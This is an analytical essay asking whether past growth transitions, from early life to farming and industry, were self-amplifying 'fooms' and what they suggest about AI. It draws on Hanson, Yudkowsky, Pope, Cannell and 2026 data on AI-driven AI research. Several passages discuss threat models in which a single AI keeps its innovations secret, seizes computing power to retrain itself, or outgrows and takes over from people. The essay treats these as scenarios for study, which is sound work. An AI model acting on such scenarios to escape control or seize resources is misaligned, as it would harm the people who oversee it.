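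If growth began in 1600, the steam engine did not start it. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking at earlier changes, such as printing and the spread of literacy, the decline of feudalism, the Reformation and the expansion of trade. The economic historian Robert Allen has proposed one way trade could have set off a self-amplifying loop. In his account, trade made England richer and raised wages, which made it worthwhile to invent labor-saving machines, and cheap coal made those machines affordable to run. Profits from the machines then paid for more invention. The loop could start only in a country that already had high wages and cheap coal.

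### Why the population loop weakened

The third step in Kremer's argument, that more food leads to more people, was weak in England before industrialization. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half its losses. Incomes could therefore stay well above subsistence for generations, although over thousands of years the population had time to catch up.

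In the twentieth century, this step reversed. According to Open Philanthropy, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by about half by 2020. Worldwide, women had an average of almost five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. The economist Oded Galor attributes the fall mainly to technological progress, which had earlier increased the population. As progress made skilled work more valuable, parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each of them.

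This explains why von Foerster's curve failed so soon after he published it. Kremer's estimates used data only up to 1960, just before births began to fall. When Roodman included the later slowdown, his B for population was about half Kremer's, and the median date for an infinite population moved to 2175.

Output can still feed back into growth without more births, because richer societies can spend more on research and train a larger share of their people to do it. But so far this has not sped up growth in the leading economies. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration, while research spending has increased enormously. Roodman cites evidence that ideas are becoming harder to find, so sustaining the same growth takes more research. A society can offset this for a while by turning more of its people into researchers. Once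 that share stops rising and the population stops growing, growth can accelerate further only if each researcher becomes more productive or something other than people does the research.

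## Did one group outgrow all the others?

World totals don't show whether one group outgrew the others, so Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree that history had sped up and still disagree about who gained. *Tracing the steps*, a set of notes on their 2011 debate, quotes Hanson asking whether a small nucleus will end up controlling all resources or a whole civilization will take part.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about locality. Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every month could come true without any single AI suddenly taking over. He put the probability of such a takeover at under 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

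In 2014 Hanson illustrated his doubt with a blacksmith. Suppose someone in the year 1000 hears that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful and that it involves iron and coal. They might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry in his workshop, carries it to the town square and orders everyone to bow. This seems silly now because industry needed thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in thousands of places to run it. Hanson thinks no single project could invent intelligence either, because he sees it as a name for being good at many mental tasks.

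The example is a good argument against a lone blacksmith pulling far ahead, but a country has thousands of workshops and might still pull far ahead of other countries. So for each past transition, we have to ask how large the winning group was.

### How long must a lead last?

An innovator stays ahead until others copy, buy or inherit the innovation. Hanson calls this spread "leakage". Let a group's output double every D years, and suppose that everyone else grows at a fraction λ of the group's rate because of what leaks out. If the group starts with a share s of the total, it overtakes all the rest combined after

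T = D × log₂((1 − s)/s) / (1 − λ)

The table gives T in doublings of the group's own output.

| Starting share | No leakage (λ = 0) | Half leaks (λ = 0.5) | Nine tenths leak (λ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 6.3 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| One millionth | 20 | 40 | 199 |

With a doubling time of fifteen years, a group that starts with a thousandth of the world economy needs 150 years to catch up with the rest if none of its gains leak to others, and 1,500 years if nine tenths do. A small group can win only if it keeps its advantage through many doublings or takes what others have. Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that allows for both. In the scenario Hanson rejects, a small team finds a powerful AI design, keeps it secret, and becomes better than the rest of the world at innovation,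 theft or both. He compares this to a super-villain comic-book plot.

### Hanson's falling advantage

In *History of Transition Inequality*, a 2008 blog post, Hanson estimated how much the first group gained in each transition.

| Transition | Hanson's estimate of the first group's gain |
|---|---|
| Multicellular life | A lineage that was probably tiny came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth |
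| Humans | Later waves of migrants from Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones |
| Farming | Invading farmers supplied about 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali |
| Industry | Western Europeans raised their share of the world's descendants by a factor of less than 2.5 |

The last figure is a rough upper limit. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from that 18%. Half divided by 18% is actually 2.8, but the difference hardly affects his argument. He concluded that first movers had gained less each time.

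A day later, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he offered three possible reasons. People have become better at sharing information, so an insight can spread without the people who had it displacing anyone. Economies have also become more interdependent, which makes it harder for one part to displace another. The third reason is that each doubling now contains fewer generations. Suppose the first group always keeps its lead for half a doubling time and has 1% more descendants per 25-year generation while it leads.

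| Growth mode | Generations in half a doubling | Relative gain in descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging (230,000 years) | 4,600 | over 10¹⁹-fold, so total replacement |
| Farming (860 years) | 17 | 19% |
| Industry (15 years) | 0.3 | 0.3% |

This explains the trend in descendants almost by itself, but it also shows that the trend is a poor measure of wealth or power. A country can become dominant in less than a generation without its people having more children. One reader objected on the blog that the important inequality is in power, and Hanson had already granted that Western Europe gained more in output than in descendants. His series would be more convincing if he had used one measure of power throughout, though nobody has such a measure for early animals.

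### One ancestor for all of life

The rise of life looks like the most local transition because all known organisms descend from a single ancestor, but common ancestry doesn't show how much better the winning lineages were or how quickly they won. Chance alone can eliminate equally capable lineages. In a simple model where N cells reproduce equally well and their number stays constant, only one cell's descendants remain after about 2N generations on average. For a pool of a billion cells that divide once a day, this would take about 5.5 million years. For microbes spread through an ocean, it would take far too long, so some lineages probably won because they were better.

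The last common ancestor also lived alongside other lineages. Moody's team dated it to about 4.2 billion years ago and inferred that it was part of an established ecosystem. The other lineages have no known descendants, although some of their genes may survive.

Those genes could survive because microbes don't inherit all their DNA from their parents. A bacterium can also pick up DNA from its surroundings or receive it from another species, which is how antibiotic resistance often spreads. In 2008 Tal Dagan and colleagues studied 181 genomes of bacteria and archaea, the two groups of cells without a nucleus. They estimated that on average at least 81% of the genes in each genome had moved between lineages at some point. A useful gene could therefore spread widely even if the species in which it first evolved didn't outgrow the others.

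Multicellular life is also a less clear case than Hanson suggested. Plants, animals and fungi became multicellular separately, so the multicellular organisms that make up most living matter do not descend from a single multicellular ancestor. Hanson took the date of his first transition from animals, which make up less than 1% of the mass of life by Bar-On and colleagues' estimates. The strongest case for locality in early life is its shared chemistry. One system of DNA, proteins and genetic code displaced any rivals it had, and everything that now competes on Earth already uses it.

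### How completely did Homo sapiens replace other humans?

When *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa, Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, and the related Denisovans lived farther east. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after sharing Europe with *Homo sapiens* for several thousand years. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa still have about 1–2% Neanderthal ancestry, while people in Africa average about 0.3%, mostly because some migrants later returned. Some groups in New Guinea, Australia and the Philippines have up to about 5% Denisovan ancestry.

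Different people carry different fragments, so in 2014 Benjamin Vernot and Joshua Akey could recover about 20% of the Neanderthal genome from the DNA of 665 living people. Some genes from archaic humans were useful, such as a Denisovan variant that helps Tibetans live at high altitude. Genes had also passed the other way, and a study published in 2024 estimated that Neanderthals got 2.5–3.7% of their ancestry from early *Homo sapiens*.

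The replacement was still nearly complete, and it didn't need a large advantage. To go from one tenth of the Neanderthals' numbers to ten times their numbers, the newcomers had to gain on them by a factor of 100. Over 5,000 years, or 200 generations, this takes a relative advantage of

ln 100 / 200 ≈ 2.3% per generation

Nobody in a band of foragers could have noticed that. Hanson's average doubling time of 230,000 years can't describe this event, because at that rate the newcomers' population would have grown by only 1.5% in 5,000 years.

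It is less clear that better brains or culture caused the difference. *Homo sapiens* had reached western Asia more than 100,000 years ago without replacing the Neanderthals, so any decisive advantage came later or depended on conditions. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed in 2017 that repeated migration from a larger African population could have led to replacement even if neither species had an advantage. Neanderthals were also few and lived through abrupt climate changes. The outcome was local to one species, but that alone doesn't show that the species had undergone a foom.

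### Did farming spread by migration or by copying?

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson writes that a few of the world's 4 million foragers settled down to farm, and that their communities soon contained most of humanity. He also estimates that invaders supplied only 20–50% of the later population, which implies that many foragers joined those communities instead of dying out.

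Ancient DNA now allows a direct test, and in Europe it shows much more replacement than Hanson thought. Farmers from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, began to settle southeastern Europe about 8,500 years ago. Their descendants carried farming across the continent, and the first farmers of central Europe typically got less than a tenth of their ancestry from European foragers. This share later rose to around a quarter in several regions as the two populations mixed. In Britain, where farming arrived about 6,000 years ago, migrants replaced nearly all of the local ancestry.

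Farmers could achieve this because their numbers grew much faster in newly settled land than they did on average over the long run. If farmers start as 1% of a region's people and grow by 1% a year while the number of foragers stays constant, they outnumber the foragers in about 460 years. Foragers had about 18 generations to copy them, but taking up farming meant learning many new skills, obtaining seed and animals, and keeping land that farmers also wanted.

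This farming spread differently within the Near East, where it originated. In 2016 a team led by Iosif Lazaridis found that the first farmers of the southern Levant (around modern Israel and Jordan) were genetically very different from those of the Zagros Mountains in Iran. Each group descended mainly from local foragers. Later work found that the first farmers of central Anatolia did too. Neighboring peoples had either copied farming from one another or developed parts of it themselves, and no single group had replaced the rest.

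Both patterns occurred close together in northwest Africa. According to a 2023 study led by Luciana Simões, farmers from Iberia settled in what is now Morocco about 7,400 years ago, and a nearby community of local ancestry took up their practices. Hanson's range of 20–50% is therefore too low for the first farmers of Europe and too high for some communities elsewhere. Farming also began independently in China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea, among other places, so no one group of farmers outgrew the whole world.

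Farmers also replaced other farmers on a large scale. Migrants from continental Europe began arriving in Britain about 4,400 years ago, and within a few centuries they had replaced about 90% of its ancestry. Disease, war or social organization can let one group displace another without any new growth mode, so the fact that farmers replaced foragers does not prove that farming alone was the cause.

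### How far ahead did Britain get?

Historians can only roughly measure Britain's lead in output. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the rise in Britain's share of world output during the Industrial Revolution at eightfold. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates give a similar increase, from about 1% in 1500 to 9% in 1870. But Britain's share was already about 3% in 1700, so it only tripled during the period most people would call industrial.

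Britain's lead was larger in manufacturing, which Paul Bairoch, another economic historian, estimated separately.

| Share of world manufacturing | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2% | 4% | 20% | 23% | 19% | 14% |

Even at its peak, Britain made less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. The United States had overtaken it by 1900, and Germany had by 1913.

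Britain had tried to keep its technology from leaking abroad by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting the export of many machines until 1843. Neither measure worked well. Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. In the early 1780s, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann built a mill near Düsseldorf using Arkwright's methods and named it Cromford. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, left for America in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island the next year. Individual machines spread in ten to twenty years, but the leading follower countries needed about a century to match Britain's whole industrial economy.

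Much of the world took far longer. In Bairoch's estimates, China and India together made more than half of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and only about 8% in 1900. Historians call this gap between the industrializing nations and the rest the Great Divergence, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) borrows the name. Hanson treats Western Europe as the unit that pulled ahead in the Industrial Revolution, because Britain gained little on its neighbors while the region gained a great deal on outsiders. In Hanson's growth model, industry complements farming, so outsiders could still share in industrial growth by selling food and raw materials.

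In the early twentieth century the British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land and contained about a quarter of its people, though Britain itself never produced much more than 9% of world output. The gains from industry were therefore far more concentrated in one group when measured by control over others than when measured by descendants, as in Hanson's figures.

Forethought argues that a country can outgrow everyone else only if it starts with more than half of world output. Such a country could refuse to trade with the rest and still pull away, whereas a smaller one depends on trade that also helps the others grow. Britain never came close to half. Forethought calculates that an increase like Britain's, which was eightfold, would take the United States to about 70%. The United States already has a quarter of world output, so its share can't rise eightfold, but the ratio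 of its output to everyone else's can. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of 73%.

### The size of the winning group

Whether a transition was local depends on where we draw the boundary around the group.

| Transition | Largest group that clearly outgrew its rivals | What leaked to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Early life | All descendants of one ancestor | Genes, between lineages |
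| Humans | One species | A little DNA, between human species |
| Farming | Populations within a region, such as Anatolian farmers in Europe | Crops, animals and skills, to some foragers |
| Industry | A group of countries | Machines, workers and knowledge, within decades to neighbors and much later elsewhere |

Hanson is right that no known individual, workshop or small team has outgrown the world on its own. His claim that the first movers' advantage has steadily declined is weaker, because farmers replaced foragers in parts of Europe nearly as completely as modern humans had replaced the Neanderthals. The clearest difference is between transitions within our own species and those that crossed a species boundary, because foragers could learn to farm and Germans could learn to spin cotton by machine, while chimpanzees could learn neither.

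### Who could copy an AI?

The Skeptic in *Surprised by Brains* expects chimpanzees to take part in the hominids' economy of ideas. He appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. Suppose that in a day a hominid can make ten tools or fill ten baskets with fruit, and a chimpanzee can make one tool or fill five baskets. To fill a basket, the hominid gives up making one tool, but the chimpanzee gives up only a fifth of a tool, so both gain if the chimpanzee gathers fruit and trades it for tools. The Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return would be worth. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the gain from trade exceeds the effort of arranging it.

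In the comments, Hanson agreed that the species boundary had mattered. Chimpanzees could not acquire the changes that made human brains different, so those changes could spread only as humans did. But people also spread innovations by imitation and talk. He asked what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading the same way.

Yudkowsky answered that even if AIs traded better algorithms and hardware with one another, which he thought unlikely, people couldn't buy an improved cortex or faster neurons for themselves. He argued that by the time technology made that possible, an AI could use the same resources to build a much better brain from scratch. Hanson replied that other AIs could still use the improvements. He asked why one AI's innovation wouldn't soon spread to the rest, and why an unfriendly AI would choose war over trade.

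Yudkowsky explains why people might fall behind AIs as a group, as chimpanzees fell behind humans, while Hanson explains why one AI might not outgrow the others. Both could be right, in which case AIs as a group would outgrow people, but no single AI would outgrow the rest. That would not help the people left behind, but it differs from the scenario to which Hanson gave a probability of less than 1%.

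For a single AI to win, its owners or the AI itself would have to stop the leakage. One reader of *Surprised by Brains* suggested that AIs with different goals would have a motive for secrecy, because each would want to determine the goals of the next generation. A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* pointed out that a rival can take apart a plow or a steam engine, but not software that stays on its owner's server. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* added that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AIs did the sensitive research, because no people would know the secrets. On this view, even a small nation could win with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. These are plausible reasons to expect less leakage than in the past, but no historical case tests any of them.

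Hanson later repeated that a foom requires one venture to keep all others from using its key innovation while it grows. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that a superintelligent AI could create a highly productive economy of its own, whatever the rest of the world was doing. A commenter there objected that this assumes the outcome, because an AI has such abilities only after it has surpassed the other AIs. The objection is sound for the early stage, when the AI still depends on what its rivals can also buy.

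The outcome therefore depends partly on how much a single innovation can achieve before others have it. According to AI Impacts, Hanson said that examples of "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. In the simple model above, a project with a millionth of the world's output needs twenty doublings to pass everyone else, even with no leakage. If it doubled every week, it would have to keep its secret for about five months. If half of its growth rate leaked to others, it would need more than nine months to pass them.

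## What would a past foom show about AI?

Someone who accepts that the rise of humans or industry was a foom might conclude that fooms are physically possible, that they are common, or that an AI foom would resemble the earlier ones. These conclusions need very different amounts of evidence.

One real case is enough to show that fooms are possible. The commenter who counted biology, brains and farming as fooms claimed little more than this, saying that several past fooms give us no confidence that physics forbids them. snewman didn't dispute this, and replied that the post's title only says an explosion "might never happen". But a past case shows only that something like it can happen. Our species got from stone tools to rockets in a few hundred thousand years, which leaves open whether a machine could advance as far in weeks. We also can't infer the odds of a foom from our own existence.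 Even if only one planet in a billion produced a species like ours, everyone who wondered about the odds would live on one of those planets.

To show that fooms are common, we would have to count the times one could have happened but didn't, as well as the times one did. We could expect the next foom to resemble the last only if both had the same kind of cause.

### Counting past fooms

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simple rule for turning a count into a probability. Suppose that something has happened in k out of n trials, and that we began by treating every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that it happens in the next trial is then

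(k + 1)/(n + 2)

The table applies the rule to the four transitions on Hanson's list (animal brains, humans, farming and industry).

| Definition of a foom | Past fooms out of 4 | Chance that the next transition is one |
|---|---|---|
| A self-amplifying rise, much faster than what came before | 4 | 5/6, or 83% |
| The same, with one group replacing nearly all its rivals | 1 (humans) | 2/6, or 33% |
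| Hanson's local explosion | 0 | 1/6, or 17% |

All three rows use the same history, so the chance falls from 83% to 17% only because the definition of a foom gets stricter. Two people can therefore agree on every date and still disagree about how common fooms are.

None of these figures is a usable forecast, because Hanson chose the four cases for having sped up growth, which guaranteed a perfect success rate. A fair count would also include feedback loops that began and then died out, such as Engelbart's laboratory. If there were 36 such failures and four successes, Laplace's rule would give 5/42, or about 12%. But nobody knows how many failures to count, since any improved plow that helped someone make a better one might qualify.

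We also can't use the rule to date the next transition. Four transitions in 600 million years is an average of one every 150 million years, which would make the chance of another in a given century about 1 in 1.5 million. But two of the four happened in the last 10,000 years, and at that rate the chance is about 1 in 50.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters use to predict a new one. Hanson's reference class is changes of growth mode, and Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had nearly made his argument just by calling all of them "singularities". If AI is counted as another such change, the earlier ones imply a world economy that doubles in weeks, with the gains spread widely.

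Hanson defended his abstractions by saying that economists had already tested them on other growing systems. That is a good reason to prefer them to Yudkowsky's untested ones, but it is weaker support for Hanson's own forecast, because those systems were mostly industrial economies run by people. There are only two or three cases for testing whether the abstractions also describe a jump from one growth mode to another.

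AI also belongs to the reference class of technologies that could make someone very rich. Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that such technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He lists a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. On that record, a sudden leap in AI looks unlikely, while Hanson's list makes a new growth mode look almost overdue. To choose between these predictions, we have to ask what caused the earlier leaps and whether the same cause is at work in AI, because counting more cases won't settle it.

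### Can an AI improve what improves it?

Yudkowsky argues that AI would be more explosive than any of the past cases. Unlike natural selection or human engineers, an AI that could rewrite its own code would improve its own ability to make improvements, and the improved version could do the same.

Yudkowsky expected a loop closed in this way to either die out soon or explode. Steady growth would require the returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason why they should.

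People have also improved how they think, through writing, mathematics and computers, so the contrast with AI is less complete than Yudkowsky made it. Present AI systems are also far from his ideal case, because they help design successors that take months to train and don't redesign themselves as they run. Still, his argument doesn't depend on the past transitions, and if it is right, AI could do more than those transitions suggest.

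### Did humans leap for a reason that doesn't apply to AI?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope accepts that humans suddenly pulled ahead, but argues that the cause is absent from AI development. That cause was culture, which saved part of the learning that other animals lose when they die. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. He calculates that if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survives in culture, knowledge still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

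Pope argues that AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. In his view, the best way known to get more capability from a given amount of computing power is to train one large model, so developers have no reason to split that power among millions of small models and then delete them. Each leading model also uses far more computing power than its predecessor. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about a ninth as much as the newest, so developers would gain little even if they could reuse all of that training perfectly.

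Developers do use a lot of computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. But even if nothing learned in the experiments survived, OpenAI would have wasted only nine times as much computing power as it used for the final runs, while Pope puts the corresponding ratio for evolution at about a billion.

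Pope compares people who expect AI to repeat the human leap to car designers who fear that their cars will explode because another company's cars, which had land mines for hubcaps, did.

The figure of 100,000 is very rough because it treats one update in one brain as equal to one generation of natural selection. In Perreault's data, artifacts changed only about six times as fast as animal bodies over a thousand years, although the data track traits such as the size of a pot, which is a poor measure of technology. But Pope's argument would still hold if the number were much smaller, since it requires only that culture made use of a large amount of learning that had previously gone to waste.

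A more serious objection is that AI has a similar gap. When a model works out something useful during a task, the discovery is usually lost when the task ends, and thousands of copies may have to make it again. If running copies could keep and share what they learned, progress might jump. Developers already recover some of this learning by training new models on the output of old ones, so the gap is probably much smaller than it was for animals, but nobody has measured it.

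Pope thinks a fast takeoff is still possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out new data that teaches them useful skills. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human leap, and thinks we should judge them by evidence from AI rather than from evolution.

### A foom that can happen only once

Cannell agrees with Pope about the cause of the human leap. According to *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, the foom has in a sense already occurred, and "it was us". Human brains are ordinary primate brains, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer, and the leap came when language linked them together. Cannell holds that this transition happens only once. AI systems learn from what people have written, so they start with the benefits of culture and can't get the same jump from it. He still expects them to transform the world, because they can run much faster than people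 and need not die.

One reader pointed out that growth jumped again long after people had fire, stone tools and probably language, and that industry seemed to need only a few new ideas in Renaissance Europe, with no change in the brain. Cannell replied that writing, printing and computers were further improvements, but outside the brain. The reader accepted this but thought it hardly mattered, because if a few ideas could set off industry, slightly better minds might also change the pace of technology enormously.

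Cannell's claim is plausible for language, but it doesn't rule out some other change of similar importance. For example, AI systems might merge what separate copies have learned (as *Foom & Doom 1* suggests), which people can't do with their brains.

Another reader thought that Cannell's case "proves too much". Cannell argues that evolution has already made brains efficient, so a sudden, enormous improvement in the software of intelligence is unlikely. But animal brains were presumably efficient too, and humans still far surpassed other animals. Cannell can answer that humans did so through culture, but then his case would depend on there being nothing like culture left to discover, rather than on brains being efficient.

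He also calculated how fast an AI could retrain itself. In 2023 the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform roughly 10²⁶ operations a day. Cannell estimated that training a human-level AI would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and that each further level would take ten times as many as the one before. At the upper estimate, an AI that controlled all of those chips would need about twelve days to train the next level. At the lower estimate, it could train two levels in little more than a day, and the third would take about twelve more days. Cannell thought it unlikely that an AI could get control of so many chips.

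Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Three years at that rate would cut the twelve days to about eight hours. But they also cite growth of four to five times a year in the computing power used to train notable models, so a model ten times larger than the newest one may remain just as hard to train quickly. Cannell's limit is a better argument against a foom in hours or days than against one that takes a year.

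### What the human brain does prove

Byrnes expects researchers to discover a simple, general learning algorithm, and his main evidence comes from humans. The design of the brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had any obvious connection to life on the savanna. This argument doesn't require AI to repeat human history.

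He thinks going from an AI that looks irrelevant to one that is superhuman would then take zero to two years. Self-improvement might shorten this, but he considers it a side issue, because an AI that is excellent at AI research would by then be excellent at most other things too. He does not see what could slow such a project down once the algorithm begins to work.

The brain is strong evidence that a general learning algorithm can exist, but weaker evidence that AI will improve suddenly once someone finds one. Natural selection produced the human brain through millions of years of mostly small changes, and researchers might also find the algorithm one part at a time. Early versions could then be useful for years before later ones became superhuman.

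Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also rely on the human case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They use it to show how much power intelligence gave one species, and to argue that training an AI to behave in a certain way doesn't ensure that it will want what its makers intended. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners, which provide almost no energy. The argument about goals would also apply to a slow takeoff, so it doesn't depend on whether human evolution was a foom. Pope rejects the comparison because people today learn their tastes in the modern environment, rather than being trained in the ancestral one and then released into this one.

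### When does self-improvement spiral?

snewman cited evolution because its feedback had petered out before producing a singularity. Forest fires burn out too, and the Cambrian explosion stopped, though biologists disagree about why. When readers objected, snewman conceded that some of the historical loops are still running. The examples were only meant to show that a loop can stop.

snewman was arguing against a piece of reasoning that people often treat as a mathematical certainty. It begins with the claim that AI near human level will help with AI research, adds that this can be repeated indefinitely, and concludes that AI will spiral upward as soon as it can contribute. The conclusion doesn't follow, because each round of help may produce a smaller gain than the last.

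Davidson's r, the number of doublings in software quality per doubling of total research, measures whether that happens. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as good does twice as much research a year, but the next doubling also takes more research, by a factor of 2^(1/r). The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2

With r = 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.7 times as much research as the last one, so it takes 35% longer even at twice the speed. With r = 1.3, it needs only 1.7 times as much and takes 15% less time. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

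| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 16 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Fifth doubling | 39 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 14.5 years | 12 months | 3 months |
| All ten (about a thousandfold gain) | 53 years | 10 years | 5.4 years |

The AI systems improve themselves in every column, but progress speeds up only in the last one. If r stayed at 1.3 forever, infinitely many doublings would happen within about 6.8 years.

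Recent estimates mostly put r above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty substantial. The estimates come from a period when people did the research, so they may not hold once AI systems do it. snewman suspects that r could be lower while AI is passing through human level.

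Even with a high r, building each new system takes time. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time", and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless this time shrinks toward zero. Suppose every generation takes three months and the first four gains are 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold. After a year the system is 32,768 times as capable, which most people would call a foom, but the curve never becomes vertical.

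Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity in a finite time, as with dx/dt = x·log x. A loop therefore has more possible outcomes than the two Yudkowsky describes, dying out and exploding. Ord expects any period of such growth to end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further. A training run can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though developers can also improve a finished model with additional training. The human generation time of about 25 years hardly changed as farming and industry developed. Steps in AI research can therefore be much faster than those in human evolution, even if each brings only a modest gain.

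### Does it matter who is in charge?

The power-based definition of foom requires humans to still be mostly in charge when the rise happens. The skeptic who proposed it expects weaker AI systems to spread through the economy first and take over most of the work and much of the power. A runaway system that appeared after that would not count as a foom, and our AI successors would have to deal with it. The skeptic also expected no sudden jump before then, defined as a more than 10,000-fold increase within a year in the computing power behind the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms. For comparison, the skeptic estimated that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each raised the computing budget about a hundredfold.

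One reader objected that human control and self-improvement are physically unrelated, because an AI that improves itself a millionfold does the same thing whether people or other AIs are running the world. The reader added that the other AIs, being weaker, would also face the danger, and might cause it by building something stronger. The skeptic replied that people should concentrate on the problems they will face and make sure their AI successors have good tools and goals.

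Davidson's median scenario begins with five years of double-digit economic growth. Then, once AI can do all the work, software becomes a million times as efficient and hardware a thousand times as efficient within a year. Together, these gains far exceed the 10,000-fold threshold, but the scenario might not qualify as a foom if people had already lost control during the first five years.

The condition is useful for deciding what people should prepare for now, but it can't make a runaway process less likely. Someone who uses it to predict "no foom" may expect the same physical events as someone who predicts a foom.

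### How strong is the feedback in 2026?

AI systems already do much of AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development on its own, with only broad human supervision. By August, that share was 26%. All these figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the research and development shares.

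At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Willison (2026) guessed that the steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Such figures show how much researchers use AI, but spending on agents can grow faster than the rate of discovery.

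A test by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, found much smaller contributions. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In that contest, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and The Decoder reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1%. Six AI models started from a highly optimized version with budgets of up to $10,000 and achieved only small gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help pick apples, and notes a widespread view that AI still gets only the low-hanging fruit.

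Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing. Their yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Three quantities determine the strength of the loop:

- A one-point rise in the score increases research effort by some percentage, which is the least certain of the three.
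- Greater research effort makes algorithms more efficient. In the past both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that they rise in proportion.
- More efficient algorithms raise the score, by about 6.5 points whenever efficiency grows 2.7-fold.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if one extra point leads to at least one more, which requires each point to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume AI gave little or no benefit in early 2025, when the company's best model scored 16 points lower. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% per point. Each point would then lead to a little over half a point more, which is too little to sustain the acceleration.

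Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But their conclusion also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. They mention a recent estimate that counts all parts of AI development and puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% figure. If AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the gain is about 4% per point, which is below either threshold. They also think each point has recently been adding more to research than before, so an average over 16 points may understate the loop's current strength.

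A strong loop could also produce only a spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by only about half, because people still have to pay for the other process. AI might also become very good at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as speeding up code, without getting much better at other work in the economy.

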